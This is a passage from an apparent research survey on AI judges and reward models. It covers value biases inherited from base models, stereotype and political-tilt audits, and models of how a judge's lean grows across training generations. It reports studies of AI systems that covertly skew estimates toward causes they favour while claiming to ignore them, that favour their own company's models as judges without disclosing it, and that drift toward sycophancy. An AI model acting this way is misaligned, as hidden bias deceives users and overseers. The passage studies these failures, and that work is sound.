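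In the real comparison, "Freedom" scored highest among 85,517 tokens, and "Love" scored lower than every token except a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes. The gap generally grew with model size, so the difference is not limited to small models.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the small instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons collected by the developer Skywork, the gap between the two reward models narrowed for the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. On another dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000, and more data reduced the gap further. They estimate that it takes at least about 100,000 comparisons to overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma.

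A large developer can reach that threshold, since Anthropic used about 318,000 comparisons in its original Constitutional AI experiment. But it may not apply to other base models. The researchers' Qwen-based reward models favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and the gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models remained at the largest amount of data. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

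Training two reward models on more data brings both closer to the preferences in that data, which may not be neutral. If an AI judge supplied the comparisons, a developer who adds more of them could replace the base model's lean with the judge's.

### From one word to a full reply

One-word answers have no padding, tone or structure to influence the score, and a researcher can test every possible one. But reward models are built to score full answers, and their scores for single words can be strange. In one Llama-based model that Christian and colleagues trained, the top five answers to the "greatest thing" question were "groot", "LOVE", ".SUCCESS", "LIFE" and "imagination".

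A full reply also combines values that the word test separates. Advice to arrange paid help for the widowed father protects the daughter's freedom, but it may be worded in terms of love and family throughout. Advice to move home may present the move as her free choice. A reward model that ranks "love" above "freedom" could prefer either reply. The 2025 study found similar patterns in answers of up to about nine tokens, which is shorter than most sentences. The word test is therefore good evidence that the base model affects a reward model's values, but weak evidence about which reply a given model would choose.

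### Stereotypes and benchmark rank

Developers who choose a reward model by its benchmark rank may not get a less biased one. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested this on 27 models, of which 16 were dedicated reward models and the rest were chatbots whose training implies a reward. One of their tests, StereoSet, gives a short context and two possible continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The results below are for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which was also one of the ten in the word test, with percentages calculated from the published log-odds.

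| Subject of the stereotype | Pairs | Model preferred the anti-stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Occupation | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure of 49% looks neutral only because opposite leanings cancel out. The result on religion could be due to chance, since there were so few pairs. The gender and occupation results are typical. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes, 12 significantly preferred occupational stereotypes, and none significantly preferred the anti-stereotype on either subject.

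Across the 24 models with a RewardBench score, higher-scoring models tended to show less racial stereotyping (rank correlation 0.56) and less religious stereotyping (0.52). On gender, the correlation was −0.37, so higher-ranked models did slightly worse, if anything. The gender trend came mostly from the difference between chatbots and dedicated reward models. Among the dedicated models alone, rank did not significantly predict stereotyping on gender or occupation. The correlations for race and religion came largely from differences between base-model families. Within a family, higher-ranked models did not tend to stereotype less, so a developer would learn more about a model's stereotyping from its base model than from its rank.

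The same models gave different results on a second test, WinoGender, which uses sentences about people at work that are identical except for the pronoun. The reward model scores each version. ArmoRM, another Llama-based model, scored the female version higher about half the time, which suggests no gender bias. Yet on StereoSet it scored the gender stereotype higher in about two-thirds of pairs, the highest share among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. The tests may measure different things, since a model can favor neither "he" nor "she" overall and still give higher scores to stereotyped descriptions of women.

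The wording of an audit's prompts can affect the result as much as the subject does. Skywork's model chose the female version in 27% of WinoGender pairs, but in 39% when the prompt included an explicit instruction to complete the sentence. On short moral cases from ETHICS, the highest-ranked of the five models picked the acceptable act 39% of the time under one prompt and 99.6% under another. The first result alone would suggest that the model could not tell right from wrong. An audit of values should therefore report results for several wordings, just as a test of position bias should present the responses in both orders.

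### Telling a reward model what the user values

If a judge is biased, a developer might try to override the bias by describing the user's values in the prompt. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on four general models acting as judges and two trained reward models. GPT-4o wrote opposing replies to real questions that people had asked chatbots, such as "Do you consider family important?", and then rewrote each reply in 16 styles that varied in length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. The user profiles combined answers from real respondents to the World Values Survey with a set of preferred styles.

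When given no profile, all six models leaned towards secular replies, which treated God as unimportant and expressed little national pride. They leaned less strongly towards self-expression, which puts quality of life above economic and physical security. This is more direct evidence about value-laden responses than the word test, because the models compared full replies. But Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs were not true opposites. On abortion, one reply might take a side while the other was merely more neutral, so a model could appear to favour a value when it was favouring caution. The finding also doesn't settle whether the models have a Western skew, because no raters from different countries took part.

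With a full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, the best model picked the reply that suited the user about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99%, partly because the researchers had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 made every such choice correctly. The gap still suggests that the models had trouble finding the few relevant statements in the full profile. Developers who store long user profiles would do better to select the relevant parts before asking a model for a verdict.

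When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models chose the style match about two times in three, an average margin of 33 percentage points. This preference persisted when the profile had four statements of each kind, so the longer list of values did not cause it. Suppose the daughter's profile says that she believes children should care for their parents in person and that she likes brief, confident replies. Such a judge would often choose a brief, confident reply that tells her to stay where she is. The six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use profiles better.

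### Three judges and a balanced answer

Some developers use several judges from different companies and treat their agreement as a sign of fairness. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) is a good example of why this can fail. It puts eight models through 20 role-played political disputes, on subjects such as the minimum wage and police cameras. Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then score the answers. Khetan and Khetan chose these judges because, in early tests, Grok's own answers were furthest right, GPT's furthest left and Claude's in between. The judges' scores agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.84 to 0.91.

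To check the judges, the researchers had them score three prepared answers on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The left-wing answer averaged +50.1 and the right-wing one −62.3. All three judges placed the balanced answer left of centre, although their politics supposedly differed. Its scores averaged +15.5, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 across the judges.

The scoring system may explain this better than the judges' politics. Each judge scores ten traits from 0 to 20. The researchers subtract 10 from each score, multiply the result by a weight and add up the totals. Traits such as egalitarianism count towards the left, and traits such as respect for tradition count towards the right. But "nuanced pragmatism" also counts towards the left, with a weight of 0.875, and "moral certainty" towards the right, with a weight of 1. A balanced answer that gets 18 for nuance, 4 for certainty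 and 10 for everything else would therefore score 8 × 0.875 + 6 × 1 = +13, to the left, although it favours neither side on the other eight traits.

A shared political lean among the judges would produce the same agreement, and the published figures can't separate the two explanations. High agreement shows that the judges applied the same standard, but that standard may be biased. A fourth judge using the same ten traits would not help.

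The tilt changes which model appears closest to neutral. On the published scale, Grok is closest at −7.8, compared with +24.8 for Claude and +38.6 for Llama. Measured from the balanced answer, Claude is closest at 9 points to the left, while Llama is 23 points to the left and Grok 23 points to the right. Khetan and Khetan also report other overall scores for Grok, as low as −22.7, so its exact position is uncertain. A single balanced answer is weak evidence for recentring the scale, but it does show that a score of zero cannot be assumed to be neutral.

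### Whether the written reasons reveal the judge's values

A judge's explanations may not reveal what it values, because they can leave out whatever influenced the verdict. A judge that calls one reply to the daughter more respectful of her own life seems to value independence, but something else may have led it to prefer that reply.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) defines value leakage as a model's values influencing its answer against the user's wishes. The leakage is covert if someone who took the model's statements at face value would think the answer unbiased. In one test, the user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and says that an estimate above some threshold will send money to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause. Other runs swap the causes. An unbiased model's estimate should favor the good cause half the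 time, but the estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

Models differed in how much they disclosed. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause, whereas Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet while revising the estimate until it fell on the good side. A reader who believed Claude's explanations would not have found the bias easier to see if they had been longer.

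In the experiment closest to AI judging, coding agents picked the best of four answers to each question in a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to two stronger and two weaker models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An unbiased judge would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 chose the answer labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. Agents from both companies also favoured the labels of stronger models. Betley and colleagues checked 250 runs for each agent on each of two sets of questions and found none in which the text shown to the user mentioned that the labels had played a part.

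Trust in stronger models may explain some of this, since a label is a reasonable clue to quality when answers are hard to check. But the agents' own ratings of the labelled models did not explain the preference between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, which makes bias towards their own company more plausible, at least for Claude. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's agent, which favoured its own company's label on only one of the two sets. Telling both agents to load only the questions and answers removed the effect, but asking them more generally to be fair removed it only for Claude.

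Bias can also affect which reasons a model gives. Betley and colleagues had a user ask for research papers to help decide whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how workers can make a dull job more meaningful in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as somewhat more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. Each answer might look reasonable on its own, so the pattern is visible only when the answers are compared. A judge with a view on family duty could similarly favour replies that share it, praising one for its warmth and another for its practicality.

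Despite these results, a judge's explanation can still expose a factual mistake or a misreading of the question, and some models do report what influenced them. The experiments detect bias only across many runs, so they can't show that any single explanation was false. None of them had a model compare replies to a moral question. The idea of leakage is also harder to apply there, because a judge can't choose between the two replies to the daughter without relying on some view of what matters. Its values leak only if they differ from the ones the developer or user wanted it to apply, so someone has to state the intended values first.

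### What developers publish about their judges

A constitution is one way to state a model's intended values, but few developers have published one. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude's constitution as one of a small number of public specifications that cover a broad range of model behaviour, along with one from OpenAI. Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI gives more detail about the judging itself, but it describes an experimental assistant, not the judges behind today's products.

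Like the short principles of 2022, a detailed constitution leaves much for the judge to decide. Gaebler and colleagues turned Claude's constitution into 329 criteria that a judge can score separately, such as whether a reply overstates certainty or gives overly harsh feedback. The constitution leaves much of the balance between its principles open, so they asked three open models to rank replies under it and found the criterion weights that best predicted the rankings. The fitted reward contained an unintended incentive for sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user's stated opinion.

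The weights make a large difference. When the researchers raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, the models they trained moved to the right, even on political topics left out of training. Two developers could therefore adopt the same constitution and produce chatbots with different politics. The estimated weights describe only how Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS apply the document, not the reward that Anthropic used to train Claude.

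Other published material has similar limits. xAI publishes the instructions it gives its chatbot Grok, including one to pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" when a user demands a partisan answer, but it could give a judge different instructions. Outsiders can learn more about open reward models, because anyone can download and test them, and the base model is usually known. However, Ghate and colleagues call the training data of the models they tested opaque. Christian and colleagues traced the preference for freedom or love to the pretrained models, but could not trace it to any particular text in those models' training data.

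None of these audits tested a model known to be the judge behind a current commercial chatbot. To run such an audit, an outsider would need to know which version of which model made the comparisons, what instructions it received and how the developer combined its judgments with human ones. Access to the reward model would be better, since the word and stereotype tests need only its scores. Without that information or access, outsiders can audit the finished chatbot, but they can't tell whether its values came from the base model, the constitution or the judge.

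Beltoft and colleagues propose that a constitution should also disclose disagreement. It would state who wrote it and for whom, and mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's wording alongside the majority's, with a record of who supported each. Such a document might contain two principles on what grown children owe their parents, one based on duty and one on independence. The developer would still have to decide which one the judge applies, or have it apply both and record a split verdict, but readers could see that the developer had made a choice.

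## Mathematical models of a judge that trains its successors

An audit describes a judge's values at one moment, but a model that the judge helps to train may later replace it. A slight preference for advice that favours a daughter's independence could grow, level off or fade over successive generations of judges. The outcome depends on a few choices that developers make in each round of training.

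### How one round changes the odds

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving far from the model it started as. Christian and colleagues state the standard solution to this trade-off. If r(y) is the score of answer y and β is the strength of the update, then

new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(β·r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to one.

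Suppose every answer to the daughter recommends either paid help or a move home, and the judge gives all answers of one kind the same score. Dividing the formula for one kind by the formula for the other removes Z, and taking logarithms leaves

new log-odds = old log-odds + β × (score gap between the two kinds).

Each round therefore adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the kind of response the judge prefers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge that picks the response recommending paid help in 62% of comparisons has a score gap of about 0.5. With β at 1, one round raises a model's rate of recommending paid help from 50% to 62%. With β at 10, one round raises it from 50% to 99%. So training with a high β can turn a mild preference into near-uniform advice in one round, without any feedback loop.

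An outsider with access to two successive models could also use the formula in reverse, dividing the change in log-odds by β to find the score gap that would have produced it. However, the formula describes the ideal end point, and real training usually stops before reaching it.

### Three worked cases

The numbers in these cases are illustrations, not estimates for any real judge. The table shows how often the model recommends paid help.

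| Round | 1. Fixed judge, model keeps its weights | 2. Current model judges, model keeps its weights | 3. Current model judges, training restarts from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 73% | 61% | 59% |
| 3 | 82% | 66% | 59% |
| 4 | 88% | 73% | 60% |

In the first case, the same judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds every round. The model's lean grows while the judge's preference stays constant, so four rounds have the same effect as one round that adds 2. If the developers restarted from the original model each time, training with this judge would always produce 62%.

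In the second case, the current model is the judge, and its preference is half its own log-odds. A model that recommends paid help 55% of the time has log-odds of about 0.20, so the first round adds 0.10, the second adds 0.15, and every round multiplies the log-odds by 1.5. After eight rounds, the model recommends paid help 99% of the time. A model at 50% would stay there unless chance moved it to 51% or 49%, and it would then keep moving in the same direction.

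The third case has the same kind of judge, but each generation starts again from the original model and its log-odds of 0.20. Its log-odds after training are 0.20 plus half the previous generation's, and over generations they settle at 0.40, or about 60%. If the multiplier is k instead of one half, they settle at 0.20 / (1 − k). A multiplier of 0.9 would give 88%, and at 1 or above the lean grows without limit. Restarting is therefore not a complete safeguard, because k also depends on β. If β is 10, a judge whose preference is only a tenth of its own log-odds has a multiplier of 1.

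In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast. Traits grew reliably only when preference training continued from the latest model.

The second and third cases assume that a model favours the same views when judging as when answering. That may be wrong, as it was for the models whose scores for story ingredients did not follow their own preferences. If the multiplier were zero, the lean would stay at 55% in both cases. If it were slightly negative, as when developers tell the judge to favour whichever view is rarer, the lean would shrink towards 50% in the second case and settle below 55% in the third.

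### When the score is the model's own probability

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a close counterpart to the second case. An answer's score there is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Putting this score into the update formula raises every probability to the power 1 + β. With β at 0.5, the log-odds between any two answers grow by a factor of 1.5 each round.

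Fu and colleagues prove that a single round of training can fail when the starting model spreads its probability thinly, and that the harm from a poor start shrinks exponentially over further rounds. But they define the "optimal" answer as the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the proof shows that the model becomes confident and consistent, not that its answer is good. The starting model still has a lasting influence, because ideal training converges on the answer that was most probable at the outset.

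That answer may not give the more common advice. Suppose the model spreads its 55% for paid help evenly over eleven wordings, at 5% each, and its 45% for moving home over three, at 15% each. One round with β at 0.5 lowers the share for paid help from 55% to 41%, because the score favors the most likely individual wordings, and those recommend moving home. Judges' preference for predictable text could have a similar effect, but a judge that reads both replies and weighs their advice would not follow this formula exactly.

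### Human answers and human verdicts

Fresh human data can stop the growth, but the kind of data matters. Suppose people write a share h of the answers in each round's training set, half of them recommending paid help, and the next model learns to reproduce the whole mixture:

new share = (1 − h) × (share after the judge's update) + h × 50%.

In the first case, the model settles near 79% instead of approaching 100% when people write 20% of the answers, and near 61% when they write half. In the second case, the judge's update multiplies a small lean by 1.5 and the mixing multiplies it by 1 − h, where h is the share of answers people write, so the lean disappears if people write more than a third of them. If they write 20%, the lean still grows, but the model settles near 84%.

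Human verdicts have a weaker effect. If votes from evenly divided people replace half the judge's comparisons in the second case, the judge's influence roughly halves, and the lean reaches 62% after four rounds instead of 73%. The votes slow the lean but don't reverse it, because they favor neither kind of answer. The human data also has to concern the preference in question. Thousands of votes on which recipe is clearer would do little to correct a lean on family duty.

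### Imitation without a judge

A lean can also grow when models only copy their predecessors. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies iterated learning, a theory from research on human culture. Each generation starts with the same initial beliefs, or prior, about which rule to follow. It sees examples from the previous generation, updates those beliefs by Bayes' theorem, picks the most probable rule and writes examples for the next generation. Ren and colleagues prove that after enough generations, all belief is concentrated on a single rule that the prior favours. This seems to contradict the third case, where restarting from the same model kept the lean near 60%.

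The outcome depends on whether each learner picks the most probable rule or samples rules in proportion to their probability. Suppose the prior gives 55% to "put independence first" and 45% to "put duty first", odds of 1.22 to 1. If the predecessor's examples fit the duty rule 1.2 times as well, the odds fall to 1.02 to 1. A learner that picks the more probable rule still chooses independence every time, while one that samples would choose duty in almost half of such cases. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes an older result that a chain of learners who sample in this way converges to the prior, so in the long run 55% of them would follow the independence rule.

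Stronger evidence can outweigh the prior. If the examples fitted the duty rule 1.5 times as well, even the first learner would choose duty. When Ren and colleagues gave models puzzles with a built-in bias, the bias grew more easily if the examples were weak evidence. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which tests the theory with fine-tuning, predicts that a large sample of 50,000 passages per generation would slow amplification but not eliminate it.

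Real training breaks several of the theory's assumptions. A model that keeps its weights does not return to the original prior, and a developer may replace the base model. In the theory, each generation also passes on only examples, whereas a judge passes on evaluations, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not directly fit this case. They allow a filter between generations that removes unsuitable rules, so that the process ends at a favoured rule among those left. A judge could act as that filter, but one that shares the model's lean towards independence would probably not remove it.

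### How much human labelling is enough

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models whose labels end up in later training data. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. The main assumption, which they call consistent calibration, is that a model's labels are never more than δ more biased than the data it learned from. They prove that the total added bias then stays below

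δ × (m + k) / m.

The reason is the same as in the third case. In the long run, the model's labels make up a share s = k/(m + k) of the data. If the model has an added bias of b, it passes on s × b, and training adds at most δ. The bias therefore cannot settle above the bound of δ/(1 − s). For example, the bias stays below ten percentage points if people supply a fifth of the new labels and each round of training adds at most two points, but there is no bound if people supply none.

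The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its labels. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a set of photographs of health workers in which nurses outnumber doctors two to one and the two are visually indistinguishable. A model that always gives the more likely label calls everyone a nurse, while a model that samples labels in proportion keeps the ratio at two to one. Developers face a similar choice when they record an AI judge's verdicts as either hard labels, which keep only the winner, or soft labels.

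The proof assumes that people keep asking the same kinds of question and that human labels keep coming from the original population. Either assumption may fail once people have used chatbots for years. The proof applies even less well to training against a judge, because that training is meant to move the model away from the mixture of answers it started with, so δ may be large. Taori and Hashimoto's bound is more relevant to chatbot text that happens to end up in later training data than to answers selected by a judge.

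### Selecting answers instead of scoring them

A developer can get the effect of reinforcement learning without running it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a setup in which a model offers several candidates, a user picks one, and the next model learns only from the picks. The user picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's score. With very many candidates, one round has exactly the same effect as the update formula with β = 1, and t rounds have the same effect as one round with β = t.

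Fewer candidates slow the process. With a score gap of 0.5 and two candidates at a time, a model that starts at 50% reaches 56% after one round and 73% after four, compared with 62% and 88% in the first worked case. The model still ends up giving only the highest-scoring answers, because the average reward keeps rising as long as its answers differ in score. If two kinds of answer tie exactly for the highest score, they keep their original ratio, so a judge with no preference between duty and independence would not change the model's split between them.

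Selecting outputs by a score can also change the mix of traits that the score does not directly measure. Ferbach and colleagues selected generated images by how confidently a classifier recognised them, and some subjects became more common than others, apparently because the classifier's confidence was higher for those subjects. A judge that rewarded confident prose could similarly favour one moral view if the model expressed that view more confidently.

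Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can drift when each round includes original data. When each selection is between two candidates, the limit applies only if original data makes up more than half the training set. Who does the selecting also matters, and they cite one image dataset whose documentation warns that its curators were mostly from WEIRD societies. The proofs for selected data assume a fixed score and a model that reproduces the selected answers perfectly. Real models learn imperfectly from limited samples, and the score changes whenever developers replace the judge.

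Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, replace the fixed score with user preferences that drift towards whatever the model shows. Without original data, the outcome depends on the starting point, as in the second worked case, and any kind of answer with a large enough early advantage takes over. With enough original data, the model and its users end up at the same mixture wherever they start.

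The proof requires a very large share of original data. Even if users chose almost at random, selected model output would have to make up less than a sixth of the training data for the guarantee to hold. If users picked the best possible answer over the worst 88% of the time, the limit would be below 0.3%. Wei and colleagues describe their constants as worst-case. Their image model stayed balanced with 10% selected output, but the theorem does not cover that experiment. Original data may also protect less against deliberate manipulation, since *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount could not offset hostile selection.

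### Retraining the reward model along the way

Many developers collect new comparisons of the latest chatbot's answers and retrain the reward model on them, which should correct the reward model's mistakes. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how this can fail. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, even though the chatbot's answers will change it at the next retraining. The chatbot drifts towards poor answers that the reward model overrates, and those answers then dominate the data for the next reward model. In small-scale tests, the error was especially likely to persist when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

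Their remedy adds the missing effect to the chatbot's objective by penalizing answers that would distort the next reward model. The mathematics assumes that each set of comparisons has a single best-fitting reward model, which is generally untrue of large neural networks. It also assumes that every answer has one true quality for retraining to recover, which is doubtful when people disagree about what the daughter should do.

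## Training experiments over successive model generations

The worked cases show when a judge's bias would grow, but their numbers are invented. To find out what happens in real training, researchers have to train a model, use it to produce data for a successor, train the successor, and repeat. Most such experiments so far have left out either the judge or moral values.

### Seven traits over many generations

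Roe and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments, on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They seeded each chain by training a model on a few examples of one trait. The seven traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, contempt for humanity, sycophancy, a habit of giving harmful advice ("misalignment") and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. GPT-4o-mini then scored each generation's replies to 12 prompts for trait strength and coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplified if any model from the fourth generation onward scored at least 15 points above the seeded model.

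The experiment used three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a new model imitates its predecessor's replies to people asking for advice. In synthetic document training, it imitates free-form documents. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of replies, one marked chosen and the other rejected, without a separate reward model.

| Method | Each new model starts from | What happened to the traits |
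|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Original model | Mostly persisted or faded |
| Supervised (hopelessness) | Previous model | Much the same as with restarts |
| Synthetic documents | Original model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Synthetic documents | Previous model | Did not grow |
| DPO | Previous model | Bliss and lucky grew strongly, contempt for humanity moderately, misalignment barely |
| DPO | Original model | Mostly did not grow |

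Under supervised training, whether a trait grew depended on tiny changes in the amount of data. The lucky trait grew when the researchers seeded the chain with 24 examples and sampled 30 or 40 replies per generation. With 26 seed examples, it nearly disappeared by the sixth generation. Larger samples of 250 or 1,000 replies kept bliss roughly constant, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 generations without growing.

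Chance probably explains much of this. If half of a model's replies show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about nine percentage points, and the next model learns from that sample. With 1,000 replies, the typical error is under two points. Roe and colleagues also reran set-ups in which a trait had grown. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 reruns when they kept the seeded model and changed only the later random choices, but in only one of 170 when they also retrained the seeded model. But hopelessness grew in 20 of 30 reruns from the same seeded models, so some of those models were prone to it.

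Traits did not grow in the document chains that kept the previous model's weights, so keeping the weights did not produce growth by itself. In every DPO pair, the chosen reply came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, so each round pushed the new model further from the original. Traits also grew when the rejected reply came from the model two generations back.

The restarts may have prevented growth only because the training was gentle. DPO has a penalty, β, for moving away from the starting model. (A small β allows a large change here, the reverse of its role in the update formula for reinforcement learning.) Under the same idealised assumptions as the worked cases, training on these pairs to the end point would give

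new log-odds = starting model's log-odds + (predecessor's log-odds − original's log-odds) / β.

Suppose the original model recommends paid help to the daughter 55% of the time and its successor 60%. With β at 0.4, the highest value in the experiment, the next model's rate would rise to 67% after a restart and to 71% if it built on the successor. Most runs used at most 160 pairs per round and trained on each pair only once, so they probably stopped far short of the end point these figures describe. In the one restarted set-up where a trait did grow, the researchers used more pairs and a constant learning rate, and the growth ended after the second round. Restarting is still safer, but it may protect less when a developer trains more intensively.

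### Whether growth ruins the model

Roe and colleagues argue that loss of coherence is a natural deterrent, because a growing trait tends to ruin the model. Under supervised training, the lucky chain eventually replied almost entirely in emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies or echoed the prompt. DPO did less damage. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became very short within four rounds.

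Sycophancy is an exception. In the few supervised chains where it grew, the replies settled into a template of praise but stayed fluent, and they endorsed plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils. A bias about family duty would presumably resemble sycophancy more than the emoji case, because a model can recommend paid help every time in fluent prose. A developer who watched only for incoherent replies would miss the change.

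GPT-4o-mini measured the traits in this experiment, but no AI judge chose the training data. The newer model's reply won every comparison by rule, which Roe and colleagues intended to represent users who consistently prefer the latest model. A judge that sometimes preferred the older reply would weaken the training pressure towards a trait, and one that disliked the trait would reverse it. The DPO results therefore show what happens when selection always favours the newer model, but not whether a judge would select that way.

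Most of the traits were also moods or manners. One prompt, used for several traits, was "Does family matter more than anything else?", which is close to the daughter's question. But the scorer rated the replies for bliss or hopelessness and did not record which side they took.

### Models that score their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on its own judgments, reasoning that a fixed reward model can't improve while the chatbot trains against it. In each of three rounds, they had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt and score them, then trained it by DPO on the resulting pairs. They reported that the model became better at following instructions and at judging. It also passed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which an AI judge compares answers.

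Follow-up work found that the judging improved less than the answers did. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and encourages the model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore has the same model compare pairs of its own judgments, in addition to writing and judging answers. The judgments it prefers become training data for the judge. When scores are close, the method favours the shorter answer to counter verbosity bias.

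The table shows how often each judge agreed with human rankings of general chat answers. Each range covers two ways of handling ties.

| Round | Self-rewarding with length control | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63–65% | 58–62% |
| 2 | 64–67% | 67–68% |
| 3 | 60–62% | 63–65% |
| 4 | 61–62% | 63–65% |

Both judges agreed with people most after the second round and less after that. The self-rewarding judge finished slightly below its first-round level, while the Meta-Rewarding judge finished above its own. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that later rounds bring less improvement because the model's text drifts away from the human text on which it learned to judge. A judge that gradually came to prefer its own style would show the same decline, and agreement rates aren't enough to distinguish the two causes. The declines are also only a few points, too small to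 conclude that self-rewarding judges generally get worse.

None of these experiments tested how judges score value-laden responses. The agreement rates combine every kind of chat request, so a judge could start scoring answers about family duty differently without visibly changing the rates. Some later work is even further from value questions, such as *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), which applies the method to single steps of mathematical reasoning.

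### A model that judges its own moral arguments

The closest thing to a test on moral questions is *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026). They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small open model from Google, on 156 dilemmas drawn from four nineteenth-century novels. For each dilemma, a logic program checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. The daughter's question might fail that check, since paid help with regular visits would partly fulfil both duties.

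The model argued each dilemma from five assigned viewpoints, such as utilitarianism or the ethics of care. It wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then compared all 28 pairs in both orders, choosing the better argument overall each time. If its verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The judge and the writer shared weights, so every training step changed both. This is close to the worked case in which the current model judges and keeps its weights, but with many small steps instead of a few large rounds.

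| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Moral verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picked the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| As a judge of human arguments, changed its verdict with the order | 29.9% | 38.5% |

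The trained model gave firmer and more consistent moral verdicts, but there is no evidence that they were better. It sided with the narrator about as often as before, even when the researchers told the same conflict from the other person's side. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict bases it on whatever the user has said, because that is the most readily available premise. If so, the daughter would get clearer advice, but it would depend more on how she described her brother.

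The last row of the table shows that the model became less sensitive to order as an adviser but more sensitive to it as a judge. When it reached a stable verdict, it picked the argument that people preferred as often as before, about 82% of the time, but the share of pairs without a stable verdict rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. The worked cases were based on the assumption that a model's preferences as a judge follow its preferences as a writer, and this result is a reason to measure both.

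The average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite a length penalty. The judge preferred longer answers, so the researchers subtracted a penalty based on each answer's length relative to the other seven in its group. This cancelled the preference almost exactly within each group, but the penalty didn't account for growth shared by all eight answers. To stop verbosity from building up over rounds, a developer would have to compare each answer's length with a fixed length or with the length of the original model's answers.

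The clearest change was in tone. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more common, and the judge rewarded them more than any other measured feature. This happened under all five viewpoints, so the training spread a way of arguing rather than a particular doctrine. The main results don't show whether the model came to favour one kind of duty over another.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version only once and never trained against a fixed judge, so they can't tell whether self-judging caused the changes or whether any judge of argument quality would have done the same. Adding four examples to the original model's prompt made it more consistent than the trained model. But the examples also increased its acceptance of the user's framing far more than training did, to 29% of posts.

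### Growing fond of one's own text

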